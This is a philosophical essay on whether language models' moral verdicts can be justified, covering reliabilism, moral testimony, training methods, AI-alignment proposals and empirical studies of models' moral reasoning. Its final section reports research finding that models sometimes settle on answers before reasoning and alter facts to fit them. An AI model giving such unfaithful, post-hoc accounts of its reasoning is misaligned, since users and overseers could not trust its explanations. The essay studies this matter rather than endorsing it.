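According to the first group of objections, moral beliefs lack something that knowledge requires, such as a causal connection or safety. Schechter replies that even if this is right, the beliefs might still be justified and true, which should be enough for a realist. Such objections would be more serious if, as Lutz proposes, learning that a belief fails a requirement for knowledge removed its justification. Schechter finds this implausible. Suppose I learn that anyone in my room with a justified true belief about the weather is right only by accident, as Smith was about Brown being in Barcelona. I may then have to accept that I don't *know* it is raining, but this gives me no reason to doubt that it is.

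The second group appeals to irrelevant influences. Schechter points out that these are everywhere. In his example, he went for a walk because it was sunny, turned left and right more or less at random, and happened to read the menu of a vegan ice cream shop. None of those causes had anything to do with what the shop sells, but he is justified in believing that it sells knishes. He thinks the deeper worry about moral beliefs is the absence of *relevant* influences.

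The third group consists of Harman's argument about the burning cat, which Schechter gives some weight. We shouldn't believe in extra facts without a good reason, so a realist can't treat her view as the default. But Schechter thinks any good reason would be enough, so moral facts don't have to explain our beliefs to be worth believing in. Enoch, for example, argues that people who deliberate about what to do have to assume that there are independent truths about what they should do.

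The fourth objection is that, if realism is true, our moral beliefs are *unlikely* to be reliable. Schechter replies that unlikely things happen all the time. If he tosses a coin twenty times, the exact sequence he gets has a probability of about one in a million, but this is no reason to change his mind about how coins work. He adds that evidence of reliability wouldn't remove the puzzle. If an oracle with an excellent record told us that our moral beliefs were reliable, we would still wonder how they came to be so.

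That leaves the demand for an explanation, which philosophers borrowed from Field's challenge to mathematical platonism. A hundred heads in a row are as likely as any other particular sequence of a hundred tosses, but they call for an explanation in a way that a jumbled sequence doesn't. A sequence that spelled out the opening lines of *Hamlet* in Morse code would also call for one. Schechter thinks that the reliability of our moral beliefs is striking in this way, and that a theory is worse if it can't explain a striking fact.

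He separates two questions. The first is how a mind with roughly correct moral principles reaches correct verdicts, which is fairly easy to explain. It applies the principles to the facts, as the anti-pain program applies its premise to the patient. The second is how the mind came to have roughly correct principles. The program got its premise from a programmer who typed a minus sign because she thought that pain was bad, but then we need to explain how she came to be right.

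Schechter thinks a realist may use moral beliefs in answering the objection. The objection is supposed to reveal a tension within the realist's own view, so she can use everything in that view to resolve it. But she has to explain why her moral beliefs are reliable, or at least sketch an explanation. She can't just argue that they are reliable and that there must therefore be some explanation.

He considers third-factor explanations the most promising, but none developed so far satisfies him. If none can be made to work, he thinks, the best a realist can do is admit that the unexplained reliability counts against her view and argue that the view is worth holding anyway.

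## Is being reliable enough to be justified?

Suppose a language model's moral verdicts are mostly true, although nobody can explain why. Philosophers disagree about whether this reliability is enough to make the verdicts justified.

### Process reliabilism

*Process reliabilism* is the theory that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Goldman proposed it in 1979, after giving up his causal theory of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains his reasoning. We consider beliefs justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which mostly produce true beliefs, and unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, which often produce false ones. The theory sets no exact threshold, but a process presumably has to be right well over half the time.

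A process can be reliable without involving the facts that the beliefs it produces are about, so a reliabilist can accept that moral facts cause nothing and still think some moral beliefs are justified.

Goldman added a separate rule for reasoning. He called a process *conditionally reliable* if it tends to give true outputs when its inputs are true. Such a process justifies a conclusion only if the premises were already justified.

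The model's argument about the doctor's lie is valid, so the step from the premises to the verdict is conditionally reliable. The verdict is therefore justified if reliable processes produced the premises. The most disputable premise is the moral rule about taking decisions away from people. If the training that produced this rule tends to produce true moral rules, the rule is justified even if nobody knows that the training is reliable.

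Reliabilism is less favorable to the medical student in Chicago in 1961. If her teachers were usually wrong about what patients should know, her belief that kindness required silence came from an unreliable source and so wasn't justified, even though she had every reason to trust them. Some reliabilists would say she was blameless but not justified. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, illustrates the distinction with a driver whose broken speedometer shows 59 when he is doing 61 in a 60 zone. He breaks the limit but has a good excuse. Beddor is not fully satisfied with this answer, because people in such a position seem to believe what they should. It is hard to say what else the student ought to have believed.

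### Norman the clairvoyant

The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that a reliable process isn't enough to justify a belief. In his example, Norman has a power of clairvoyance that is always right, but he has no evidence for or against it. He believes, on a hunch, that the US president is in New York. The belief comes from a perfectly reliable process, so simple reliabilism implies that it is justified.

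BonJour thinks reliability isn't enough. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he has no reason for that belief, so he shouldn't base anything on it. If he doesn't believe it, he has no idea how he could know where the president is, and he should dismiss the thought as a hunch. Either way, he is being irrational. This example supports *internalism*, roughly the view that what justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. Reliability often isn't accessible, because it depends on what the world is like.

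A model that made reliable moral verdicts but had no evidence of their reliability would be much like Norman. An internalist would deny that being usually right is enough to justify its verdicts.

Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman has evidence that he is not clairvoyant. If he were, he would surely have noticed by now that his strange hunches kept turning out to be true. Evidence that removes a belief's justification in this way is called a *defeater*. Beddor tests the reply with Baby Norman, who believes through clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no chance to check his power, so the lack of a track record is not evidence against it. Beddor is inclined to think the baby's belief is justified.

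If Goldman is right, reliability can be enough for justification when a believer has no evidence that she is unreliable. But a language model is not in the baby's position. The text that companies use to train current models contains many reports of such models contradicting themselves, and many arguments that nobody is reliable about ethics. Anyone who had read it would need some evidence that she was reliable before she could reasonably trust her own moral verdicts.

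She couldn't get that evidence by checking the verdicts against themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she concludes that the tank is as full as the gauge says, and that the gauge was therefore right. After enough such successes, she decides that the gauge is reliable. Each step seems to use a reliable process, but her method could never have shown that the gauge was wrong. A hospital would make the same mistake if it asked a model a hundred moral questions, accepted all the answers and recorded a hundred correct verdicts.

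### Which process?

Even if reliability is enough, we have to know which process to assess. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, Smith looks out of his window and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. We can describe the process that produced his belief as vision, which is fairly reliable, or as recognizing a maple by the characteristic look of its leaves, which is more reliable. We can also describe it as identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually very unreliable, although here the obstruction is a pane of glass. All of these descriptions are accurate, so a reliabilist has to say which one determines whether Smith's belief is justified.

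The problem is at least as bad for a language model. Suppose someone who knew all the moral facts marked a model's answers, with these invented results:

| Description of the process | Questions | Correct answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| This model on medical ethics | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| This model on what to tell patients | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| This model with this prompt | 1 | 1 | 100% |

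If justification requires 80 percent reliability, the verdict about the doctor's lie is justified under three of these descriptions and unjustified under the fourth. Whether a belief is safe depends on a similar choice, but here the choice of description determines whether the verdict is justified.

The narrowest description of the process makes the theory useless. With the random choice of words turned off, this process is about 100 percent reliable when the model's answer is a necessary truth, and about 0 percent reliable when it is a necessary falsehood. A verdict would then be justified exactly when it was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that critics have raised a similar objection to one proposed solution to the generality problem, that it may make reliability the same thing as truth.

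One way to avoid an arbitrary choice is to use the descriptions that ordinary people find natural. Beddor reports an experiment in which Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of the 16 prompts, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. Other participants rated how reliable the characters' methods were, and these ratings correlated strongly with ratings of how justified the beliefs were. These results suggest that this approach could work for human beliefs. But people have far less practice in describing how a language model reaches a verdict, and "it reasoned" and "it repeated what it had read" could both seem natural.

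Jack Lyons proposes looking instead at the algorithm that produces a belief and the factors that systematically affect how well it works. For Smith, these factors include the lighting and how he directs his attention. How to apply this to a language model is less clear. At one level, a model runs the same algorithm for a recipe as for a question about lying, so the relevant process would simply be "this model". To define the process more narrowly, researchers would have to identify the computations that matter for questions about patients, which they can only partly do.

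Chappell points out that describing a process broadly can have an odd consequence. The anti-pain and pro-pain nursing programs both apply a premise about pain without making any mistakes. If pain is bad and we assess the programs together, their shared process is right half the time. If someone then makes 98 more copies of the pro-pain program, the process is right only 1 percent of the time, although the anti-pain program hasn't changed. Chappell thinks we should treat a thinker's starting beliefs as part of the process and assess the two outlooks separately. That seems sensible, but it means we have to decide whether a program's premise about pain is true before we can tell whether the program is reliable.

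### A psychology that fits the reasons

Chappell's own account of justification resembles reliabilism but depends less on a thinker's surroundings. He calls some psychologies *fitting*, meaning they respond correctly to the reasons there actually are. If one claim would be a good reason to believe another, a fitting thinker who believes the first is inclined to believe the second. For example, she might expect the future to resemble the past and start from the provisional assumption that pain is bad. The conclusions she reaches this way are justified, and they can be knowledge if they are true.

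Chappell prefers this view partly because of the brain in a vat. Suppose a duplicate of me has the same thoughts and experiences as I do, but all his experiences come from a computer. His beliefs about his surroundings are mostly false, so simple reliabilism implies they are unjustified. Chappell thinks my duplicate is just as rational as I am. On his view, thinkers whose minds are exactly alike are equally justified. The medical student could also have been justified on this view, if trusting her teachers was the right response to the reasons she had.

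Chappell also thinks that giving correct answers isn't enough. He imagines someone who finds herself automatically parroting the claim that slavery is wrong, with no understanding of why. She is right, and she would be right every time, but she seems a poor candidate for moral knowledge. A fitting thinker has a web of connected moral beliefs that reflects what actually makes things right or wrong. This shows in two ways:

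- **She recognises the same consideration in cases that look different.** If lying to a dying patient is wrong because it takes decisions from her, a financial adviser who hides from a client that his pension is gone does something wrong for a similar reason.
- **She recognises a relevant difference between cases that look alike.** A doctor who secretly gives a patient a sugar pill deceives her. A doctor who gives a sugar pill in a drug trial may not wrong the patient at all, if she agreed beforehand not to know which pill she would get.

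Both marks apply to a model as easily as to a person, and researchers have tested models' moral reasoning with pairs of cases like these. A model that called the doctor's lie wrong but saw no problem with the financial adviser's silence would seem to be parroting moral verdicts.

However, a model could show both marks and still have the wrong values. A sophisticated version of the pro-pain program could recognise that sunburn and surgery have something in common, and that an operation under anaesthetic is importantly different from one without, but still draw the wrong conclusions. Chappell's account excludes this program because its beliefs don't reflect the real reasons, but a hospital can't see that from the pattern of the program's answers. The test is therefore much less useful for detecting an intelligent defender of the Chicago doctors' view than for identifying parrots, which it does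 well.

It is also unclear how much of Chappell's account a machine could satisfy. He says a fitting agent has the right beliefs about what is intrinsically desirable and also *wants* it. A model with no desires could meet at most the belief part of this account.

### Appreciating what matters

Schechter, in *Difficult Cases and the Epistemic Justification of Moral Belief*, also argues that reliability is not enough. He considers a parent choosing between a public and a private school who knows all the relevant facts, such as how well each school teaches and how the choice would affect public finances. If the parent moved directly from these facts to "the public school is the right choice", without any sense of which facts mattered or how to weigh them, the belief would be unjustified. Schechter concludes that in difficult cases a justified moral belief requires some *appreciation* of the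 relevant considerations and how they bear on the question.

The appreciation he requires can be tacit and incomplete, and even mistaken, as long as the mistake is justified. A person doesn't need it if she relies on someone else's word, or on evidence that her gut reactions to such questions have usually been right.

Schechter's case against reliabilism involves a difficult question whose answers follow a simple pattern. Suppose that it is wrong to eat animals with a certain physiological feature and permissible to eat all others. Someone whose brain is wired to move directly from "this animal has the feature" to "it is wrong to eat it" will always be right. But Schechter thinks her belief is unjustified if she has no idea why the feature matters.

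Schechter admits that he has no general argument for his principle and relies on our reactions to cases like these. But he offers an analogy with mathematics, where nobody is justified in inferring a difficult theorem from a few axioms without some idea of a proof. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is famous for stating complicated formulas that he hadn't proved. If he had checked many of his earlier insights and found them correct, this record would justify him in trusting a new one. Without such a record, Schechter thinks, the insight alone wouldn't justify him in believing the formula. Taste is different, because people can be justified in believing that durians are delicious just because they like them, without weighing any considerations.

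Chappell's two marks are closely related to appreciation, but Schechter denies that appreciation requires a talent for similar cases. Someone might see why an act is wrong and still be unable to apply that insight to other cases because of a blind spot. Her belief about the first act would be justified, just as a student can properly solve one problem and fail at the next. Conversely, the person with the wired brain gets many cases right without appreciating anything. Success across many cases is therefore evidence of appreciation, and worth testing for, but it isn't the same as appreciation.

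On Schechter's view, it matters how a model got from the question to its verdict. Suppose the model registered that the lie would take decisions away from the patient, gave this some weight, checked whether anyone else was in danger and concluded that the lie was wrong. Someone who reached the verdict by these steps would appreciate what mattered. But if the model went straight from the prompt to "wrong" and composed the three premises afterwards, the verdict was a leap, however good the premises look.

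It is also unclear what counts as appreciation. Schechter suspects that it has to belong to the thinker as a whole, unlike the hidden rules of grammar that our brains use to process sentences, though he says he isn't confident about this. A model's network might well represent the fact that a lie takes a decision away from someone, but it is hard to say whether the model as a whole would appreciate that fact or whether the representation would only be part of its machinery.

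### Taking a model's word

A nurse who skips the model's argument and accepts its verdict relies on *testimony*, the philosophers' term for learning something by being told. Her position differs from Norman's because she may have evidence about the model even if the model has none about itself. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that the output of an accurate machine-learning model is evidence that the output is true, so an internalist can also accept that a person is justified in believing it. The nurse may not need to know the evidence herself. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2025) considers how justification is distributed across groups of people. A hospital is such a group, in which some people test a system and others rely on the tests.

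But this applies most easily to factual questions, and some philosophers think moral testimony is different. Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, argues it isn't. If a teacher tells a young child that Jupiter is the largest planet, the child seems justified in believing it, although she knows nothing about the teacher's reliability. In Jones's moral example, Jimmy is on a hiring committee with women who notice sexist behaviour that he misses, so he takes their word about which applicants are sexist. He seems to learn something about morality in the same way the child learns about Jupiter.

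Jimmy's case is fairly easy, though, because he presumably already agrees that sexism is bad and relies on his colleagues only to recognise it. A nurse who accepts a model's verdict that a patient's right to decide matters more than sparing the patient despair is relying on the model for the moral principle itself.

Whether a model has beliefs may matter less than one would expect. Jones cites the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a teacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it well, using the best available evidence. Her pupils can come to know that the theory is true even though she doesn't believe it. Jones concludes that for listeners to gain knowledge, a speaker has to be reliable but doesn't have to know or believe what she says.

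Philosophers disagree about whether a listener can have *justification* without a reliable speaker. Jones treats being told something as a source of justification in itself, so a listener's belief can be justified even if the speaker's wasn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sanford Goldberg thinks that a listener's justification depends partly on how reliably the speaker formed the belief. On his view, if the speaker's belief falls just short of the standard for justification, so does the listener's, even if the listener has reasoned perfectly well.

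Goldberg's view avoids a problem that Jones calls *justification laundering*. If I tell someone something I have no reason to believe, and she later repeats it to me, I seem to become justified in believing it. Jones replies that rival theories have similar problems. But language models make such laundering easy. The Chicago doctors could have put their rule of silence in a textbook, and a company could have trained a model on it. If one of the doctors then asked the model for advice, he would hear his own opinion from what looked like an independent source.

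Other objections to moral testimony concern understanding. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, note that it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong *only* because a priest or an ethics professor says so. They report other philosophers' suggestions that such deference may limit a person's moral growth, make her inauthentic, or keep her from contributing to her community's moral thinking. Alison Hills argues that the main purpose of moral beliefs is to let us act in morally worthy ways, which requires understanding why an act is right. On her account, someone who understands this can explain it in her own words and work out the answer in similar cases.

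These are good reasons to want more than a verdict, but they don't show that someone who takes a reliable adviser's word is unjustified. Schechter rejects Hills's abilities as conditions for justification, because a person can have a justified belief and be very bad at explaining it. He also thinks there are strong reasons to believe testimony can justify moral beliefs. A nurse who tells a patient the truth only because a trustworthy model recommended it may be justified in believing this is right. Her lack of understanding will matter when the next patient says she would rather not know, because the nurse won't be able to tell whether the old verdict still applies.

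### How people respond to a model's moral advice

A model that explains its verdict gives readers a chance to understand the verdict as well as accept it. Landes and colleagues ran three studies of whether people use that chance. They recruited participants online in the United Kingdom and gave them everyday dilemmas with a self-interested option and a generous one. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants rated what the seller should do on a scale from −50 (self-interested) to 50 (generous).

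In the first study, 189 people read advice about six dilemmas. Some read only advice favouring the self-interested option, and the others read only advice favouring the generous one. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read self-interested advice gave answers roughly 13 points more self-interested than people who read generous advice. The supposed author made no significant difference to the answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

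The second study had 490 participants, who answered a dilemma before and after using a chatbot called AdviceAI. The chatbot first answered other questions, sensibly for half of the participants and absurdly for the rest. For example, when asked how to deal with lazy teammates, the absurd version recommended that the group hold daily sessions of interpretive dance and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. All the participants then received competent advice about their dilemma. Their answers changed by 18.5 points on average. The advice moved those who had seen the absurd answers about as much as the others, although they rated AdviceAI as much less trustworthy.

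The third study tested whether reasons made a difference. Its 663 participants all used the good version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the self-interested option. It gave one group plausible reasons and another only a restatement of the dilemma. A third group got ridiculous reasons, for instance that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. Plausible reasons persuaded people no more than a recommendation without reasons did. Across those two groups, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9. The ridiculous reasons instead made answers about 7 points more generous, but the researchers hadn't predicted this and advise caution about it.

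Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice as long as it "seems good enough". This is a reasonable interpretation, but the third study doesn't quite prove that people ignored the plausible reasons. Anyone can see why a seller might want an extra $100, so hearing that reason from a chatbot may have added little, although participants said that this version raised more new considerations than the bare recommendation. The dilemmas were also much less serious than a fatal diagnosis, and GPT-4o is far behind the best current models.

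The studies measure how much people defer, not whether they are justified in deferring. Nobody scored the advice as true or false, and GPT-4o had argued for both sides of each dilemma because the researchers told it to. But the second study raises some concern about justification. People who had just read about the potted plants had a defeater for anything they believed only because AdviceAI said it. If they changed their minds out of deference, they were disregarding that defeater.

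## Where a language model's moral verdicts come from

The people who wrote the model's training text, the company that tuned the model and the user who asked the question all helped produce the verdict that the doctor's lie is wrong. If justification depends on how a verdict came about, we need to know what each of them contributed.

### From human writing to a verdict

Training begins with a huge collection of text, including novels, medical textbooks, court rulings and arguments on internet forums. Engineers adjust the model's numerical settings so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the penalty is small when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0.

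Suppose that sentences beginning "Lying to a dying patient is" continue with "wrong" 70 percent of the time and with "kind" 30 percent of the time. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of *q* and "kind" a probability of 1 − *q*, its average penalty is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is lowest when *q* is 0.7. This is so whether lying to patients is really wrong or really kind, because the penalty depends only on what people wrote.

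A good predictor also uses context. After a page from a 1950s American medical manual, "kind" might be the better guess, and after a page of the AMA's code, "wrong" would be. At this stage the model can continue the Chicago doctors' argument as easily as the argument against them, so it hardly has a verdict of its own.

The company then tunes the model to answer questions in a particular way. Lu describes the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare the model's answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The second model gives each answer a score *r*, usually on the assumption that

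P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win a comparison between them about 73 percent of the time. Engineers adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. The comparisons can also come from an AI system, which often applies principles that the company has written.

Lu concludes that the ethics of current AI systems is only an extension of the ethics of their designers, and sometimes of their users. Designers, and sometimes users, do seem to determine which of the available verdicts a chatbot gives. But the designers didn't invent the considerations it cites, most of which come from authors they have never read.

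The last influence is the prompt and any reasoning the model writes before it answers. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Its written reasoning can therefore affect its verdict, although it doesn't have to.

### Where a moral fact could get in

Whether moral facts influence this process depends on what kind of facts they are. If they are natural facts or depend on attitudes, they could influence every stage.

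| Stage | If wrongness consists in harm | If wrongness depends on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Patients and relatives describe what lies did to them | Authors state and defend their standards |
| Ratings and principles | Raters remember harm they have seen | Raters and companies apply their own standards |
| Prompt | The user describes the patient's situation | The user mentions what the patient and her family accept |

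If moral facts cause nothing, they have no influence at any stage, including on the authors and the raters, so the model starts with whatever justification human moral judgements have. If people are justified in believing that it is wrong to take someone's decisions from her, a model that faithfully passes on this belief has a decent starting point. If Street is right about realism, people's moral beliefs would be accurate only by coincidence, and so would a perfect copy of them.

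Real copies aren't perfect. Suppose that the prevailing view in the training text is correct on 80 percent of yes-or-no moral questions, and that training reverses a random 10 percent of the answers. The model will then be right

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

of the time. Random errors like these pull the model towards 50 percent, so they would slightly help a model whose sources were mostly wrong. Errors that all point in one direction can do more damage.

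Ratings are a likely source of such errors. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked people to judge justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by humans and others by language models. Participants were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whoever the real author was. Their responses were also affected by the justification's length, typos and use of words such as "lives" and "save", and they tended to disagree with cost-benefit calculations. The participants weren't training a model, but if a company's raters have similar tastes, tuning on their ratings will teach a chatbot to avoid such calculations even when they are correct.

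A model might also improve on its sources, for example by detecting a conflict between two widespread beliefs. Lu compares moral reasoning with the board game Go. The program AlphaGo first learned with human guidance, and its successors taught themselves through self-play, discovering strategies that professional players now study. But the rules of Go determine who has won each game, so the programs could be trained on whether a new strategy worked. A model that produced a new moral principle would have no such result to learn from.

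### Giving a machine debunked values

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) ask what follows for AI if evolution gave people some of their values for reasons unrelated to the truth. They focus on the *alignment problem*, which is how to make highly capable AI systems act on appropriate values.

According to one argument, all our values are deeply mistaken and we can't correct them. If this were right, an engineer couldn't make even a reasonable guess about which values to give a machine. She couldn't avoid the problem by telling it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, because her belief that a machine ought to follow the true theory is also a value judgement, and the argument would apply to that belief too.

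Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible kind. Other arguments target only some values, such as our belief in retribution or our preference for our own species. Suppose, for illustration, that people let doctors decide for them because evolution disposed them to defer to high-status members of a group. An engineer would then have a reason to give less weight to the old textbooks that recommend silence. She could do this only if she still trusted other values, such as respect for people's choices.

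Some of the difficulty remains even if morality depends on people's attitudes. Imagine a constructivist who thinks that moral facts are whatever people would believe after fully informed reflection. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if she learned how evolution had produced it. By the constructivist's standard, her belief is false, and a model that learned from her would inherit it.

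The usual training methods do little to help a model handle debunking arguments. A model that imitates people will handle these arguments as well or as badly as they do, and the experts disagree, so there are no accepted responses to imitate. Training on human ratings has the same weakness. Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to let a high-stakes decision depend on how an ordinary adult with no training in the subject responds to a debunking argument.

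A machine could also give these arguments too much weight. After learning to discard one kind of tribal prejudice, it might discard the belief that friends and family matter. It might also trace its own values to its makers' choices, although people also often influence one another's values in ways unrelated to truth.

Dale and Saad recommend building AI systems that err on the side of changing their values too little and that let people correct them. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In their example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a defender of moral duties and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers show them invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad has an origin unrelated to any moral fact. The three then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly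 larger budget, without knowing that the person is fictional, and a single vote against prevents the killing.

This is a sensible precaution against disaster. But it would do little to justify a verdict about the doctor, because three copies of one model learned from the same text and may share its mistakes.

### Learning what matters, as children do

The American philosopher Peter Railton is more optimistic about what a machine could learn from people. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he thinks that engineers should neither program a machine with moral principles nor simply match it to people's preferences, because children don't become ethically competent in either way.

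Railton starts from the way children learn to talk. Infants get little explicit teaching, but they hear a great deal of speech. They constantly predict what will come next and adjust their expectations when they are wrong, and in this way they pick up the structure of the language. Railton thinks they learn about people in much the same way. By nine months they can work out someone's goal from her behaviour, and in their second year they will help a stranger finish a task without encouragement or reward. At three or four, they resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and they give that as their reason.

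Railton suggests that general-purpose learning could also enable a machine to detect harm, need and intention, and to respond appropriately. It could begin by predicting what people will do in the next second, then in the next minute, and gradually build a picture of their goals and beliefs. It wouldn't need human feelings to do this. Like the children, it might eventually object to a rule that its teachers accepted.

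He supports this account with informal polls of his students at the University of Michigan. They considered several ways of saving five workers from a runaway trolley at the cost of one other life:

- **Footbridge.** Someone pushes a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. About 75 percent of the students said this was wrong.
- **Beckon.** Someone beckons to a man across the track, who steps in front of the trolley and stops it. Between 60 and 70 percent said one shouldn't do this, although it involves no physical force.
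- **Wave.** Someone waves the five workers out of the way, but another man sees the gesture and steps into the trolley's path. Between 70 and 90 percent said one should wave.

Railton also asked whether the students would trust a roommate less if they learned that he had done one of these things. Most said they would in Footbridge and Beckon, but most said their trust wouldn't change in Wave. He infers that their verdicts depend partly on a learned sense of what kind of person would do such a thing. He admits that the polls are only suggestive, but they make it plausible that an intuition nobody can explain is responding to something real, such as how far we can rely on someone.

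Trustworthiness and harm are natural facts and have effects, so a machine can learn to detect them. If wrongness consists in such facts, a machine that tracks them is tracking wrongness. A non-naturalist can say that these facts *make* acts wrong, as Killoren does in his Fork Model. Both answers assume the machine has learned to respond to the facts that matter morally, but a doctor could be good at detecting a patient's fear and still give it the wrong weight.

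Railton's account also fits language models less well than the systems he has in mind, which watch people and work alongside them. A language model starts with what people chose to write down. Someone describing a moral problem in writing has usually left out most of the irrelevant facts, whereas a doctor on a ward has to notice the relevant ones herself.

### Finding the relevant facts

Most tests of moral reasoning pick out the morally relevant information for the model. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey of 69 papers, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found only one that gave models a raw stream of information and had them pick out what mattered. They compare the usual method to doing 99 percent of a job for someone and then grading the last 1 percent.

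Snoswell and colleagues also object to the way researchers grade verdicts. Three quarters of the papers compared models' answers with a reference answer, often from crowd-workers. But reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so Snoswell and colleagues think there is usually no definitive answer. They would rather ask whether a model avoids clearly unreasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. A realist who thinks there is a correct answer can still accept this proposal, because a crowd-worker's answer may differ from the correct one.

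All three took part in an experiment that applies some of this. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) gave twelve short moral scenarios from published research to six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. For each scenario, a model had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Twenty-two non-experts did the same for some of the scenarios, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers.

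The researchers turned these comparisons into scores, setting the human score at 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which means its answer should beat the human one about 58 percent of the time. Three other models also did significantly better than the humans on this question. No model did significantly worse on any of the five questions.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used twelve scenarios from an unpublished collection. They removed morally loaded language and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. They added answers from professional moral philosophers and recruited 586 new judges.

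| Score for identifying relevant features (human answers = 0) | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | No significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 | No significant difference |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

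A score of −0.35 means Claude should beat the human answer only about 41 percent of the time. Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the humans in explaining why the features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. So the models were weak at recognizing what mattered, and a fluent argument can easily hide that weakness.

The reversal has other possible explanations. The published scenarios may have been in the models' training data, which would have inflated the first set of scores. The scores are also relative to the human answers, and different people could have written better answers the second time. All six models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about today's best systems.

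The philosophers did no better than the other humans on any question. Perhaps expertise adds little in everyday cases, or perhaps judges without philosophical training couldn't recognise it. The second explanation would affect the whole experiment, because its scores measure which answers ordinary people found better.

### The same dilemma in different words

A model that responds to the morally relevant facts shouldn't change its verdict when only the wording changes. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used a separate AI system to rewrite each post in eleven ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B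 were then asked to assign fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, and could also decline to give a verdict.

Small edits to a post, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts. That is close to chance variation, since the models gave a different verdict in 4 to 13 percent of cases when shown an identical post again. Changing the point of view, by retelling the story in a neutral first or third person without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3 percent of verdicts.

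Other edits added a sentence in which the narrator commented on their own behaviour. Narrators got more blame if they reported that most people thought they had overreacted, or admitted that they had reacted this way before. Saying "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often increased the blame too. Some of these shifts may be reasonable, because other people's opinions and a history of similar behaviour are evidence about what happened. It is harder to see why replacing "I" with "the main person" should change the verdict.

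The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered most. On a sample of 1,200 posts, they compared a prompt that asked for the explanation first, one that put the instructions in a separate system message, and one that gave no instructions. The two prompts with instructions led to the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time, and all three did so only 35.7 percent of the time. The sample had equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, so it probably included more borderline cases than the forum does. The researchers also had to translate free-form answers into verdicts, and two people who did this by hand agreed only 66 percent of the time. The 35.7 percent figure therefore partly reflects disagreement about what a model meant.

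Verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases, especially where nobody seemed to be at fault. A verdict on a clear case may stay the same under any fair rewording of the prompt. But a verdict is unsafe if a slightly different prompt could easily have produced the opposite. Someone who asks for advice about a hard case will usually see only one verdict, so she can't tell whether it is unsafe.

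### Whether the stated argument produced the verdict

The model's argument about the doctor, even if valid, can justify the model's verdict only if it helped produce that verdict. If the model was already set to answer "wrong" once it had read the word "lie", the verdict came from its reaction to that one word.

Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers they surveyed had investigated whether models' verdicts were really based on the justifications the models gave. Researchers have studied this question more in subjects other than morality. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term *pre-committed answer* for an answer a model settles on before it writes any reasoning, and cites earlier evidence that this happens in some reasoning tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found signs of the same thing in leading models.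 The models sometimes changed the facts between two versions of a question, in a way that supported an answer they were already biased towards.

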